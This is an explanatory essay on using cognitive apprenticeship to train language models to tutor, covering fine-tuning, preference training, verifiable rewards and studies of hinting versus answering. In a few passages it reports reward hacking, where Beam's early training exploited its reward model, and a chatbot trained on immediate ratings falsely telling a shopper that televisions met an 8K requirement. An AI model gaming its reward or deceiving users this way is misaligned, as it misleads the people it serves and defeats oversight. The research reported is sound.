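# Cognitive apprenticeship as a template for training language models to show their reasoning

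## The cognitive apprenticeship framework and how language models are trained

Cognitive apprenticeship is a theory of teaching in which an expert makes normally hidden thinking visible to a learner, then gradually hands over the work until the learner can do it alone. Collins, Brown and Newman (1987) proposed it in *Cognitive Apprenticeship* for reading, writing and mathematics, which they argued depend less on knowing facts than on how a person thinks. Its six methods are modeling, coaching, scaffolding, articulation, reflection and exploration.

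Cognitive apprenticeship may have a second use in training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people bring them work they are trying to learn to do. A developer who wanted such a model to teach could use the theory's six methods as a template for the examples the model imitates or for the score it is trained to raise. Whether that can work depends on what a teacher must do in each method and what developers can measure during training.

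### What an apprentice can see

Collins and colleagues began with a tailor's shop in West Africa that the anthropologist Jean Lave had studied. Apprentices there watch the master make garments, then try the work themselves with the master's help, then practise with less and less help. Tailoring suits this arrangement because master and apprentice can both see the work, comment on it and correct it. The finished garment also shows a good deal about how it was made, so an apprentice who sees a crooked seam can usually work out what went wrong.

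Lave hypothesizes that watching gives apprentices a picture of the whole task before they attempt any of it. (Collins and colleagues call this picture a conceptual model, which is unrelated to a language model.) The picture lets apprentices concentrate on execution, helps them understand the master's corrections, and guides them later when they work alone. It also spares them long drills in isolated subskills. In the shop Lave studied, apprentices assembled garments from precut pieces before they learned to cut the cloth.

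A pupil watching a good reader can't see her question the text, abandon a guess two lines later, or decide to go back and reread. The pupil's thinking is just as hidden from the teacher, who can't make fine adjustments to something she can't observe. Collins and colleagues trace several familiar failures to this hidden thinking. Students of mathematics learn to recognize the standard patterns of textbook problems and get stuck when a problem departs from them. Children, who have read finished prose but have rarely if ever seen a writer at work, write down their first idea on a topic, then the next, until they run out.

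In cognitive apprenticeship, teachers mostly need to make visible the part of expertise that textbooks leave out. Textbooks cover the facts, concepts and procedures of a subject. Experts also have heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often work, control strategies for choosing among heuristics and noticing when an approach is failing, and strategies for learning more. They pick most of this up through practice and seldom state it. Collins and colleagues accept that some of it may be impossible to state explicitly, so they want learners to see and use the strategies in real problems as well as hear about them.

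### The six methods

The first three methods are the core of the theory. In *modeling*, an expert carries out a task while learners watch, and voices the thinking that is usually hidden. A teacher might read a passage aloud in one voice and give her guesses about its meaning in another. In *coaching*, the teacher watches learners attempt the task and offers hints, feedback, reminders or new tasks in response to what has just happened. *Scaffolding* is support that lets learners carry out a task they can't yet manage alone. The teacher may do part of the task for them, or supply an aid, as ski instructors do when they start beginners on short skis. Teachers follow scaffolding with *fading*, gradually removing the support until the learner works unaided.

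Coaching and scaffolding overlap, and Collins and colleagues list scaffolding among the things a coach offers. The useful difference is that coaching responds to an attempt, whereas scaffolding concerns how much of the task the teacher does and when she hands it over to the student. Collins and colleagues add that scaffolding requires "accurate diagnosis of the student's current skill level or difficulty" and an intermediate step that is neither too hard nor too easy, a condition that will matter a great deal for machines.

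The next two methods help learners become aware of their own problem solving and control it. *Articulation* is any method of getting learners to put their knowledge or reasoning into words, such as questioning them, having them think aloud, or having them critique someone else's work. In *reflection*, learners compare how they solved a problem with how an expert or another student did, and eventually with their own internal standard. This often requires a record of both performances. Collins and colleagues recommend a replay that omits most of the detail and highlights the important decisions.

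*Exploration* stands by itself and is meant to make learners autonomous. The teacher pushes them to find and frame problems on their own as well as solve them, and gradually withdraws help with both. Beginners don't know how to explore a subject productively, so the teacher has to teach that too.

Collins and colleagues based the framework partly on three existing courses. Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown devised reciprocal teaching, in which teacher and pupils take turns leading a small group through a text. The leader asks a question about each paragraph, summarizes it, predicts what comes next and clears up difficulties. The method sharply raised poor readers' comprehension scores. Marlene Scardamalia and Carl Bereiter gave young writers cards with sentence openings such as "An example of this..." to prompt planning, and withdrew the cards as the pupils took over the planning. Alan Schoenfeld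 taught college students heuristics for mathematics and how to manage their use, partly by attempting, in front of the class, hard problems that the students had brought.

Each of these courses combined several methods. Collins and colleagues attribute the success of reciprocal teaching to a combination of factors, and the results they cite don't show what modeling or scaffolding would achieve alone. Anyone who hopes to build a single method into a machine is therefore relying on a method whose effect nobody had properly separated from that of the others.

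Collins and colleagues call apprenticeship "a suggestive, rather than an exact, model" for teaching. Apprentices in a workshop do whatever tasks the business brings in, which Collins and colleagues count as one of its great inefficiencies. In a cognitive apprenticeship, the teacher chooses and orders tasks for what students can learn from them. Cognitive apprenticeship also aims to teach knowledge that carries over to new settings, whereas a tailor's apprentice mainly has to learn tailoring. They add that active readers and listeners learn things from books and lectures that apprenticeship can never teach.

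Collins had worked on a Socratic tutoring program in the 1970s, and Northwestern University's *In Memoriam* (2026) credits him with leading some of the earliest work on adaptive tutoring programs, at the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman. The 1987 report closes with the hope that programmers could formalize modeling, coaching and fading and build them into personal computers, since coaching and scaffolding need more individual attention than most schools can pay for. Collins and colleagues also expected a side benefit, because anyone who tried to build such a system would have to state precisely what a teacher must know to diagnose a difficulty or give a useful hint. Similarly, a developer training a language model has to turn "good teaching" into examples, comparisons or a number.

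### Learning from examples

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of text. The company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens at this stage, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The next stage, post-training, largely determines how the model behaves towards users.

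Post-training usually opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training lowers the quantity

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The term inside the sum is the probability the model gives to the example's next token, given the prompt and the preceding part of the example. A lower loss means the model gives the example a higher probability, and so is more likely to write something like it. If the examples include a reasoning trace, the text a model writes on the way to its answer, the model learns to write similar traces. If they showed a tutor responding with a question, it would learn to do that. In both cases, the loss measures resemblance to the example, not the effect on the reader.

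The examples need not come from human experts. For the part of Beam that handles reasoning and long tasks, Reflection generated them with an earlier version of the model and kept those that passed filters for correctness and quality. The company kept this phase short and used it to set formats and introduce ways of reasoning that later training could develop.

### Learning from comparisons

For many responses no one can write down a test of quality, but people can often say which of two they like better. Preference training uses those choices. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, that gives each response a score r. WalkingLabs' *Reward Models*, a course page, states the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry formula:

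P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that raters choose A is one half. It rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to about 95% if A scores three points higher. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores affect these probabilities, so a reward of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

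In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights (its internal numbers) to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes reward models as proxy objectives. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a good response. In one early version of Beam's preference training, scores on Reflection's internal comparisons peaked and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its reward model. Reflection's main defence was to collect new human ratings of the latest model's responses every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts with five annotators for each pair, and use them to recalibrate the automatic judges.

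Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same kind of comparison without the reward model. *WildTrace* (2026) defines DPO as training the language model itself to give a higher likelihood to the preferred response than to the rejected one. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, adds that the model generates no new answers during this training, which reduces the computation needed. This limits DPO for teaching because it learns from the pairs already in the data set, and if none of them contains a good hint, it has no example of one to learn from.

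### Learning from checks

When answers can be checked automatically, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses that check instead of a reward model. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Lambert gives the example of a model asked to add the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77, regardless of how the model reached its answer. For a programming task, the program runs the model's code on known inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs.

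The training cycle is simple. The model samples several answers to each question, the algorithm moves the weights towards the correct ones, and the cycle repeats, often on the same questions. A popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which judges each response against others that the model wrote for the same question. Its measure is the advantage:

advantage of a response = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

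Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the algorithm makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A correct answer gets more weight when correct answers are rare. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't vary and the model learns nothing from the question. Reflection therefore filtered its tasks by how hard they were for the model being trained, and cut the pool from several million to nearly one million.

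The check affects the reasoning trace only indirectly. A trace that ends at the right number, 77, earns the full reward even if it is confused or a human couldn't follow it. Beam's reward also penalized length, so the shorter of two correct solutions scored higher. Reflection's engineers monitored the traces for signs that the model intended to cheat, but did not directly optimize them.

A second model acting as judge is a third source of reward, between a rater's preference and an automatic check. Developers give it a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and it judges whether the response meets them. For one group of Beam's instruction-following tasks, the rubrics averaged about 22 criteria, and a response earned its reward only if it met all of them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for hard-to-check tasks and trained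 the language model itself to judge responses against rubrics. Rubric-based judging is probably the most promising of the available rewards for teaching, since a rubric can at least include a criterion such as "does not reveal the solution", although the judge can still assess only what it can read in a conversation.

### What a reward can and cannot bring out

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model already produces some of the time. Reflection's engineers put figures on this. In their account, a behaviour that appears in a fraction π of a model's responses changes at a rate of roughly

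dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here L is the log-odds of the behaviour, log(π/(1 − π)), κη is a constant of the training recipe, and g is how far the behaviour's rewards exceed those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within the group. A behaviour spreads if g is positive, dies out if g is negative, and stays about as common as supervised fine-tuning left it if g is close to zero. The engineers fitted the constant on a single run. A companion equation for the reward then predicted the gains in 318 training runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor.

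At the start of training, the factor π(1 − π) makes a behaviour found in one response out of a hundred gain log-odds about 25 times more slowly than an equally well-rewarded behaviour found in half of them. A behaviour that never occurs gains nothing. A developer who wants a model to hint where it would normally answer will therefore need both examples that make hinting reasonably common and a reward that is higher for hinting than for answering.

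Beam is an example of this with another kind of restraint. Reflection wanted the model to respond "I don't know" when it lacked a fact, which it rarely did. The engineers first fine-tuned it on examples, about two thirds of which were responses of this kind. They then gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of p if it answers, so answering earns more than declining on average only when p is above one half. On held-out questions, the rate of confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed roughly level.

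A hint resembles an admission of ignorance in that the model holds back an answer it could have offered, but the value of a hint can't be set the same way. In reflection, every question had a verified answer, so the value of declining could be set using what a guess would have earned. The value of a hint depends on what the learner does with it, and there is no answer key for that.

### How developers combine the methods in 2026

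Few developers choose only one of these methods. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed applications from 2023 to 2025 and found a rapid shift towards combining them. In 2026, developers commonly fine-tune a model on examples, train several specialist versions by reinforcement learning, and merge these into one model. They train specialists because each verifiable reward applies only to a particular domain. According to *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), developers end up with one model for competition mathematics, another for programming and a third for following instructions, all from the same starting point.

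Developers often merge the specialists through on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own responses, and at each token the training reduces the gap between the student's probabilities and those of a specialist, called the teacher. DeepSeek merged more than ten specialists this way. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a round of general reinforcement learning followed by training for twelve specialists, while *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then specialist training, then distillation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) instead describes training specialists separately and merging their weights directly, because its developers worried that in mixed training one domain would improve at the expense of others and failures in one would spread.

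For Beam, Reflection trained two specialists with different rewards and then distilled them into a single model. One specialist was trained for reasoning and long tasks, mostly on checkable work. The other was trained for helpfulness, accuracy and safety, using a mixture of checks, rubrics and a reward model calibrated to human preferences. The domains Reflection lists for them range from competitive programming and web search to writing, document understanding and open-ended conversation, but don't include tutoring. Nothing in this method rules out a tutoring specialist, provided that someone can supply its examples and its reward.

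### The model as teacher and the model as learner

Cognitive apprenticeship can apply to language models in two ways. The model can teach a human, or it can be the learner, with developers, graders or other models teaching it. The terms "teacher" and "student" are easy to confuse here, because in on-policy distillation both refer to models.

*From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (2026) is an example of the first case. It put all six methods into the instructions for a language model that gave feedback to people who design data visualizations, and each participant tried both this model and an ordinary one. The instructed model drew out deeper reasoning about design, but participants sometimes preferred the ordinary model, depending on the task and their experience. Because the instructions did not change the model's weights, the study provides evidence about whether a model can follow the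 six methods when told to, but not about whether training could make them its default behavior.

*STRETCH the Boundaries* (2026) belongs to the second. It applies the zone of proximal development, a concept from education, to models. The zone is the range of tasks that a learner can manage with help but not yet alone. The paper draws on earlier work, including a method in which a large model gives a smaller one selective hints as it reasons.

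A model's reasoning trace can serve as modeling or articulation, depending on why someone reads it. AFT's *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a later version of the framework that the American Federation of Teachers published for classroom use, says that students need to see the teacher's thinking and the teacher needs to see theirs. The trace is modeling when a person reads it to find out how to solve a problem, and articulation when a developer or grader reads it to find out how the model solved the problem. For modeling, the person must be able to follow the trace and learn from it, so it should include the choice of approach and the point where the model gave one up. For articulation, the trace must report the reasoning the model used, because otherwise corrections will address reasoning it didn't use. Rewarding a correct final answer doesn't require the trace to meet either requirement.

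## Why training on preferences favours answers over teaching

Chatbots tend to answer the question. In *Guided Learning in Gemini*, Heymans (2025) gives the example of a physics homework problem. Google's ordinary Gemini chatbot gave all the information at once, while its tutoring mode, Guided Learning, began by breaking the problem into steps. *LearnLM* (2024), a report from the Google team that adapts Gemini for education, describes current systems as "tuned to present information by default".

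Preference training is an obvious suspect, and the case against it has three premises:

1. A reward model learns which responses raters choose when they read them.
2. Raters tend to choose complete, direct answers.
3. Learning shows only later, in unassisted performance, meaning how well the learner does without help.

If all three are true, preference training makes complete answers more likely and hints less likely, even when a hint would have taught more. This can happen even with careful raters, because a worked solution may well be a better piece of writing than a hint.

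The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that raters can't tell from reading a response how much it will teach a learner. If they could, the delay in premise 3 wouldn't matter.

### What raters judge

Premise 1 roughly describes how reward models work, but raters' choices depend on what developers ask them to judge. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), Google's first report on the LearnLM project, points out that developers train models to be "helpful" in a way that may often conflict with learning. Raters asked to judge the teaching might choose differently.

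The same request, "solve this equation", can also come from someone who needs the answer or someone who is studying for an exam, and the reward model can't distinguish the two. Suppose that 70% of raters have the first person in mind and always choose the solution, while 30% have the second in mind and always choose the hint. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model then scores the solution about 0.85 points higher for everyone. Even this fairly modest majority is enough for training to push the model towards solving the equation for the student as well.

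### Whether people prefer answers

*From Answer Givers to Design Mentors*, the study of people who design data visualizations, provides evidence on what chatbots do by default and how people react when the default changes. Its researchers started from transcripts in which 12 practitioners had each discussed a visualization twice, once with a human expert and once with ChatGPT. They coded the feedback by method, and two coders agreed well on the half of the transcripts they both coded (Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

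The researchers then built DesignMentor, a custom version of ChatGPT whose instructions followed the six methods. It first asked users about their goals, then diagnosed the design, offered hints and principles, demonstrated a solution only when necessary, and finally asked users to reflect. In the main study, 24 students, researchers and practitioners each brought a visualization of their own and a question about it. They spent up to ten minutes with DesignMentor and up to ten with ChatGPT-4o, without being told which was which, and the researchers varied the order.

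| Method | Human experts (earlier transcripts) | ChatGPT (earlier transcripts) | DesignMentor (main study) | ChatGPT-4o (main study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling | 23 | 73 | 32 | 243 |
| Coaching | 9 | 5 | 43 | 15 |
| Scaffolding | 32 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| Articulation | 15 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Reflection | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Exploration | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The coders found 73 instances of modeling in ChatGPT's feedback, but they used that label for fully formed suggestions. Modeling in Collins and colleagues' sense requires the expert to voice the thinking behind the suggestions. The coders had a separate category for voiced thinking, which they found 20 times in the human experts' feedback and never in ChatGPT's.

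The instructions changed the conversations a good deal. Sessions averaged 6.2 turns with DesignMentor and 3.1 with ChatGPT-4o. Answers to the chatbot's questions made up 8.6% of users' contributions with DesignMentor and 0.7% with ChatGPT-4o.

On five-point scales, participants rated DesignMentor higher than the other system for clarifying their goals (4.28 against 3.32), critiquing the current design (4.24 against 3.64) and making them aware of their own design decisions (4.16 against 2.92). They also found its feedback clearer, more specific, more encouraging and more relevant to their learning goals. The two systems scored almost the same for identifying next steps (3.84 against 3.80), where a chatbot that gives solutions should do well. DesignMentor scored somewhat higher for mental effort and frustration, but neither difference was statistically significant.

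Preferences varied with the stage of the work. Everyone who was still exploring ideas preferred DesignMentor, as did 90.9% of those developing a design, but 63.6% of those evaluating a finished one preferred ChatGPT-4o. The association was statistically significant (p = 0.006), though the percentages imply that the two larger groups had only about eleven people each. Advanced and expert designers also tended to prefer ChatGPT-4o, but in so small a sample this could easily be chance. One participant who wanted directness said that explaining everything to DesignMentor "felt like a waste of time".

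These results count against premise 2, at least in its general form. However, the study collected ratings and didn't test whether participants became better designers. Participants also judged a whole conversation about their own work, whereas raters in preference training often compare single responses to someone else's prompt. A hint may seem slight when first read but feel useful two turns later, so raters could prefer answers when comparing single responses even if users prefer guidance across a whole session.

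Preferences also seem to depend on whether the judge took part in the lesson or only read it. For *LearnLM*, teaching experts played learners with pairs of unlabelled tutors, and other experts read the transcripts. The readers preferred LearnLM, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained for teaching, to the original model. The experts who had played learners showed no substantial preference. In a sample of their explanations, 34% of those favouring LearnLM mentioned giving away answers, for instance because the other tutor "just gave me the answer". So did 19% of those favouring another tutor, and one expert found LearnLM too reluctant to give answers to a student who clearly needed them. Real learners may differ from both groups of experts. Three adults taking a programming course told Jurenka and colleagues that they didn't want a tutor to give too much away, because they took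 pride in doing things themselves.

In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) measured models' default preference between hints and full solutions by comparing their perplexity at the same point in a tutoring conversation. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. For one Llama model, the hint scored 2.02 and the solution 2.04 after a student's wrong answer. After a partly correct answer, the hint scored 2.07 and the solution 2.01. Sonkar and colleagues conclude that such models lean towards solutions, but these figures show almost no preference either way. The models had already been through post-training, so any preference for answers it gave them was weak once the context was plainly a lesson.

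Preference training may not be what made models answer rather than teach by default. In their survey of tutoring systems, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) observe that a model trained to be correct will usually give the student the full answer. Training with verifiable rewards could therefore have the same effect without raters. Supervised fine-tuning could too, if most of its example responses answer the question.

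### What a reader can tell about learning

Premise 3 and the unstated assumption hold up better. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) asked two university students to read mathematics tutoring dialogues and rank three possible tutor replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct response. Their rankings barely agreed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.06 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). Two annotators is a very small sample, and many of the replies were probably near-ties. Still, the annotators were predicting only the student's next response, and performance weeks later is presumably harder to predict.

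A learner's next response is some evidence of learning, so "only later" is a slight exaggeration, but the learner still has the tutor's hint on the screen when responding. Researchers also evaluate the teaching more often than its later results. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 87.5% evaluated pedagogy in some way and 38.6% measured a later outcome for the learner or the task.

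The argument therefore holds only in a narrower form. Preference training is likely to favour answers over teaching when raters judge single responses, don't know whether the user wants to learn, and never see what the user can do afterwards. Developers can change each of these conditions and have tried several ways to do so.

### Asking educators

Jurenka and colleagues at Google first trained a tutor without preferences, using supervised fine-tuning alone, though they called reward models and reinforcement learning the most promising ingredients for a good tutor. Even examples were hard to get. The team paid educators and learners to talk through a chat interface, but the conversations drifted off topic and varied in quality, so it also had models play both tutor and learner, and worked with teachers to write a small number of exemplary conversations. Educators preferred the resulting tutor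 to a prompted Gemini 1.0 on most of the qualities they rated.

By the end of 2024 the team had added preference training. *LearnLM* explains that each training conversation now opened with a system instruction from a teacher or developer, such as not to reveal the answer, which took precedence over the user's requests. Raters now judged how well each response followed this instruction, and the team trained a reward model on their judgements. The team found reinforcement learning with this reward significantly more effective than supervised fine-tuning, because the judgements captured subtle differences in how a model followed instructions over a long conversation.

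The instruction lets the reward model distinguish between the two people with the same equation, so a preference for hints in lessons no longer competes with a preference for answers elsewhere. It also let Google mix the teaching data into Gemini's ordinary training. *TeachLM* (2025), an outside account, describes the change as a move away from separately fine-tuning a teaching model. Google said it took this approach because ideal tutoring is "prohibitively difficult" to define across ages, subjects and cultures, and because teachers and developers should specify it themselves.

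Experts who read the transcripts preferred LearnLM to all three comparison models, with an average preference strength of 31% over GPT-4o, 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last figure matters most here because LearnLM was Gemini 1.5 Pro plus the teaching data. The gain is respectable, but the raters were rewarding obedience to an instruction. A model that faithfully follows a poor lesson plan earns a high score, and rewarding obedience does little to make a model teach when it receives no instruction.

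Teachers asked directly which tutor they prefer don't favour one merely because it withholds answers. One educator comparing anonymous tutors in *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025) did complain that a tutor "simply gave the answers". But in *Sherpa* (2026), which trained a tutor to adapt to a student's preferred approach, some teachers objected to too much explanation. They chose the trained tutor in 79.6% of judgements, excluding ties, but a minority preferred the untrained model because the trained tutor's explanations could be overwhelming. *PEARL* (2026) describes a tutor trained to ask guiding questions. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred it to its base model, but it lost to the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash in 55.8% of comparisons and won 38.1%. A stronger model may simply tutor better, whether or not it tends to give answers.

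### Writing the preferences

A developer can also set the preferences by rule instead of asking raters. Sonkar and colleagues did this in 2024 with conversations about biology problems. One copy of GPT-4 played the student and another played the tutor, while a smaller model, already fine-tuned on tutoring dialogues, wrote an alternative tutor reply. Both tutors labelled each reply with an assessment of the student's response, a teaching action such as "offer a hint" or "provide the solution", and the state of the current subproblem. If the two replies differed on any label, GPT-4's became the preferred one.

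Training on these pairs with DPO raised the models' agreement with GPT-4's labels on new conversations from 64% to 77% for Llama and from 65% to 74% for Mistral. The effect lasted over eight rounds of conversation, in which the Llama model that had only been fine-tuned fell from 75% to 60%, while the preference-trained versions stayed at around 75%.

Before fine-tuning, Llama was almost indifferent between giving a hint and giving a solution. Supervised fine-tuning brought its perplexity to 1.77 for a hint and 2.44 for a solution, and DPO then changed these to 1.70 and 2.45. Most of the shift away from answers therefore came from imitating good examples. The preference pairs also trained the model to do more than withhold answers, since they favoured GPT-4's reply even when the two tutors disagreed only about which subproblem the student had reached.

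In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) built each preference pair by having GPT-5 write a good reply to a wrong solution and GPT-4.1 spoil it in a chosen way. The spoiled reply might reveal the final answer, get a fact wrong, overlook the mistake, miss the misconception behind it, or be unclear. The 29,390 pairs work out at five for each wrong solution, so about a fifth directly penalize answer leakage, in which a tutor gives away the solution it was meant to help the learner find. Petukhova and colleagues gave the clarity pairs half weight after noticing that many of the supposedly unclear replies were merely paraphrases.

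In a small human evaluation, their best open model was competitive with a strong proprietary one. The benefit of adding preference pairs to supervised fine-tuning is less clear. When a small Qwen model was given only the dialogue, DPO lowered its share of factually correct replies from 43.1% to 32.9%, although DPO helped slightly when the model was told whether the student's answer was right.

Written preferences replace the raters' taste for answers with the developer's theory of teaching. If that theory is wrong, more training makes the tutor worse. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) reports such a case, in which optimizing a measure of good teaching made a model a worse tutor.

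### Ranking replies by the student's next response

Instead of relying on a theory alone, Scarlatos and colleagues ranked replies partly by their predicted effect on the student. They collected candidate tutor replies from human tutors and three language models, and gave each the score

s = λy + (1 − λ)r

Here y is the probability that the student's next response will be correct, predicted by a separate model of students, and r is GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, rescaled from 0 to 1. The weight λ was normally 0.5. If one reply scored more than 0.1 above another, the two became a preference pair for DPO.

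In one of the paper's examples, a student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half dozen, and has mistaken the $60 of revenue for profit. GPT-4o's reply works out the profit on a half dozen and asks for the total. The trained model's reply asks only for the cost of a half dozen, adding, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Both replies get full marks for teaching, but the predicted chance that the student will answer correctly is 0.59 for GPT-4o's reply and 0.84 for the trained model's. The combined scores are about 0.80 and 0.92, a large enough gap for the reply with the smaller question to be preferred.

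On the full test set, the trained model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.65 on predicted correctness, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. GPT-4o rated the trained model's teaching about as highly as its own (9.37 and 9.40 out of 10). Raising λ generally increased the number of predicted correct responses and lowered teaching scores.

A tutor rewarded for correct responses may learn to ask easy questions. It can divide a problem into steps so small that the student does every calculation but never decides what to calculate. Scarlatos and colleagues included the teaching score partly to discourage this, and report that most of the trained model's questions required more than simple arithmetic. But the reward covers nothing after the student's next response, so it can't distinguish a student who now understands profit from one who can only halve 50.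 The students were also simulated, with GPT-3.5 playing them in the original dialogues and another model predicting their responses during training.

The scores also show that withholding the answer achieves little by itself. Human tutors avoided giving the final answer in 97% of their replies but offered a useful hint in only 49%. Many just told the student to try again, which would have earned a high score under a reward for not answering.

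### Rating after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, keep the raters and change when they judge. A person who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the prediction. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating estimate

foresight value = E[U | b(z)]

hindsight value = E[U | W]

U is how well things eventually go for the user, and E is its expected value. The foresight value depends on b(z), the user's beliefs about the world given their state of mind z after the conversation, while the hindsight value depends on W, a simulator's prediction of what happens. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user more optimistic. If the simulator isn't given the conversation, the chatbot can't influence its prediction in the same way.

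Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and choosing courses. In the shopping task, each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask about features they couldn't see. Utility was −1 for buying something that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Another language model acted as the judge, supplying the preferences used in training. When the judge rated conversations immediately, satisfaction rose during training but utility fell below zero, and one chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions met the 8K requirement. When the judge saw a simulated outcome before rating, both satisfaction and utility rose.

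They then tested the shopping chatbots with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, users rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight 3.69, so an ordinary preference comparison made at that point would have shown no meaningful difference. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for the immediate-feedback chatbot and 3.71 for the hindsight one. Average utility was −0.16 with the immediate-feedback chatbot and 0.43 with the hindsight one, and the rates of regret were 64% and 23%.

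This is the best evidence that immediate ratings can miss what matters to the user, and the same thing could plausibly happen with a tutor whose explanations feel clear but teach nothing. The remedy is harder to apply to teaching. A simulator can predict the outcome of a purchase without reading the conversation, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it. In teaching, the outcome is the change that the conversation produced in the learner's mind, so the simulator would have to read the conversation and would need an accurate account of how people learn from hints. If it overestimated how much learners gain from fluent explanations, training would again favour explanations that feel clear but teach nothing.

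Developers could wait for real outcomes instead, which trials already measure. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) looked at whether learning transferred to a new topic, and Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, describes an eight-week trial of Guided Learning with 1,763 students. But a trial compares whole ways of teaching, while preference training requires judgements about which of two replies was better at a particular point. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 such comparisons for each of their tasks. A test at the end of eight weeks gives each student one score, which doesn't show which hints helped. Reinforcement learning against a simulated student, a model that stands in for the learner, shortens the wait, but developers then have to trust the simulation.

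## Modeling: demonstrating how a problem is solved

Collins and colleagues define modeling as an expert performing a task while voicing both the heuristics and the control decisions about when to use them. One heuristic for series problems is to calculate the cases n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and look for a pattern. If that doesn't help, control means working out why and choosing what to do next.

Much useful text doesn't meet this definition. An answer alone contains none of the expert's thinking. A justification written afterwards explains why the answer is right, but not how to find it. A polished solution gives steps that lead to the answer, but it leaves out whatever the expert tried and dropped, and the steps may not be in the order the expert found them.

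### One sum worked three ways

Suppose a learner wants a formula for

1/(1·2) + 1/(2·3) + 1/(3·4) + … + 1/(n(n + 1))

The bare answer is n/(n + 1). The learner can copy it down, but it won't help with the next series.

A polished proof is nearly as short. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum equals (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/n − 1/(n + 1)). Everything cancels except the first and last terms, which leaves 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1). A reader can check every line, but the only hard step is splitting the fraction, and the proof doesn't explain why anyone would think to do that.

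A think-aloud might go like this:

> I don't know a formula for this. The obvious thing is to put everything over a common denominator. I could use 1·2·3·…·(n + 1), and then each numerator is that product with two neighbouring factors missing. I can't see how to add those up, and it's getting messier, so I'll try small cases instead. For n = 1 the sum is 1/2. For n = 2 it's 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. For n = 3 it's 2/3 + 1/12 = 3/4. It looks like n/(n + 1), but three cases don't prove anything. Why would it be that? The totals fall short of 1 by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. So the kth term has to cut the gap from 1/k to 1/(k + 1), which means it ought to equal 1/k − 1/(k + 1). I'll check by putting that over a common denominator, which gives 1/(k(k + 1)), as it should. Now I can write the proof.

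The heuristic here is to try small cases. The control decisions are to abandon the common denominator and not to stop at a guess. The learner also sees where the first line of the polished proof came from.

A proof by induction would be valid, but only someone who already has the formula could use it. Adding the next term, 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), to n/(n + 1) gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the formula holds for every n if it holds for n = 1.

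### Schoenfeld's unprepared problems

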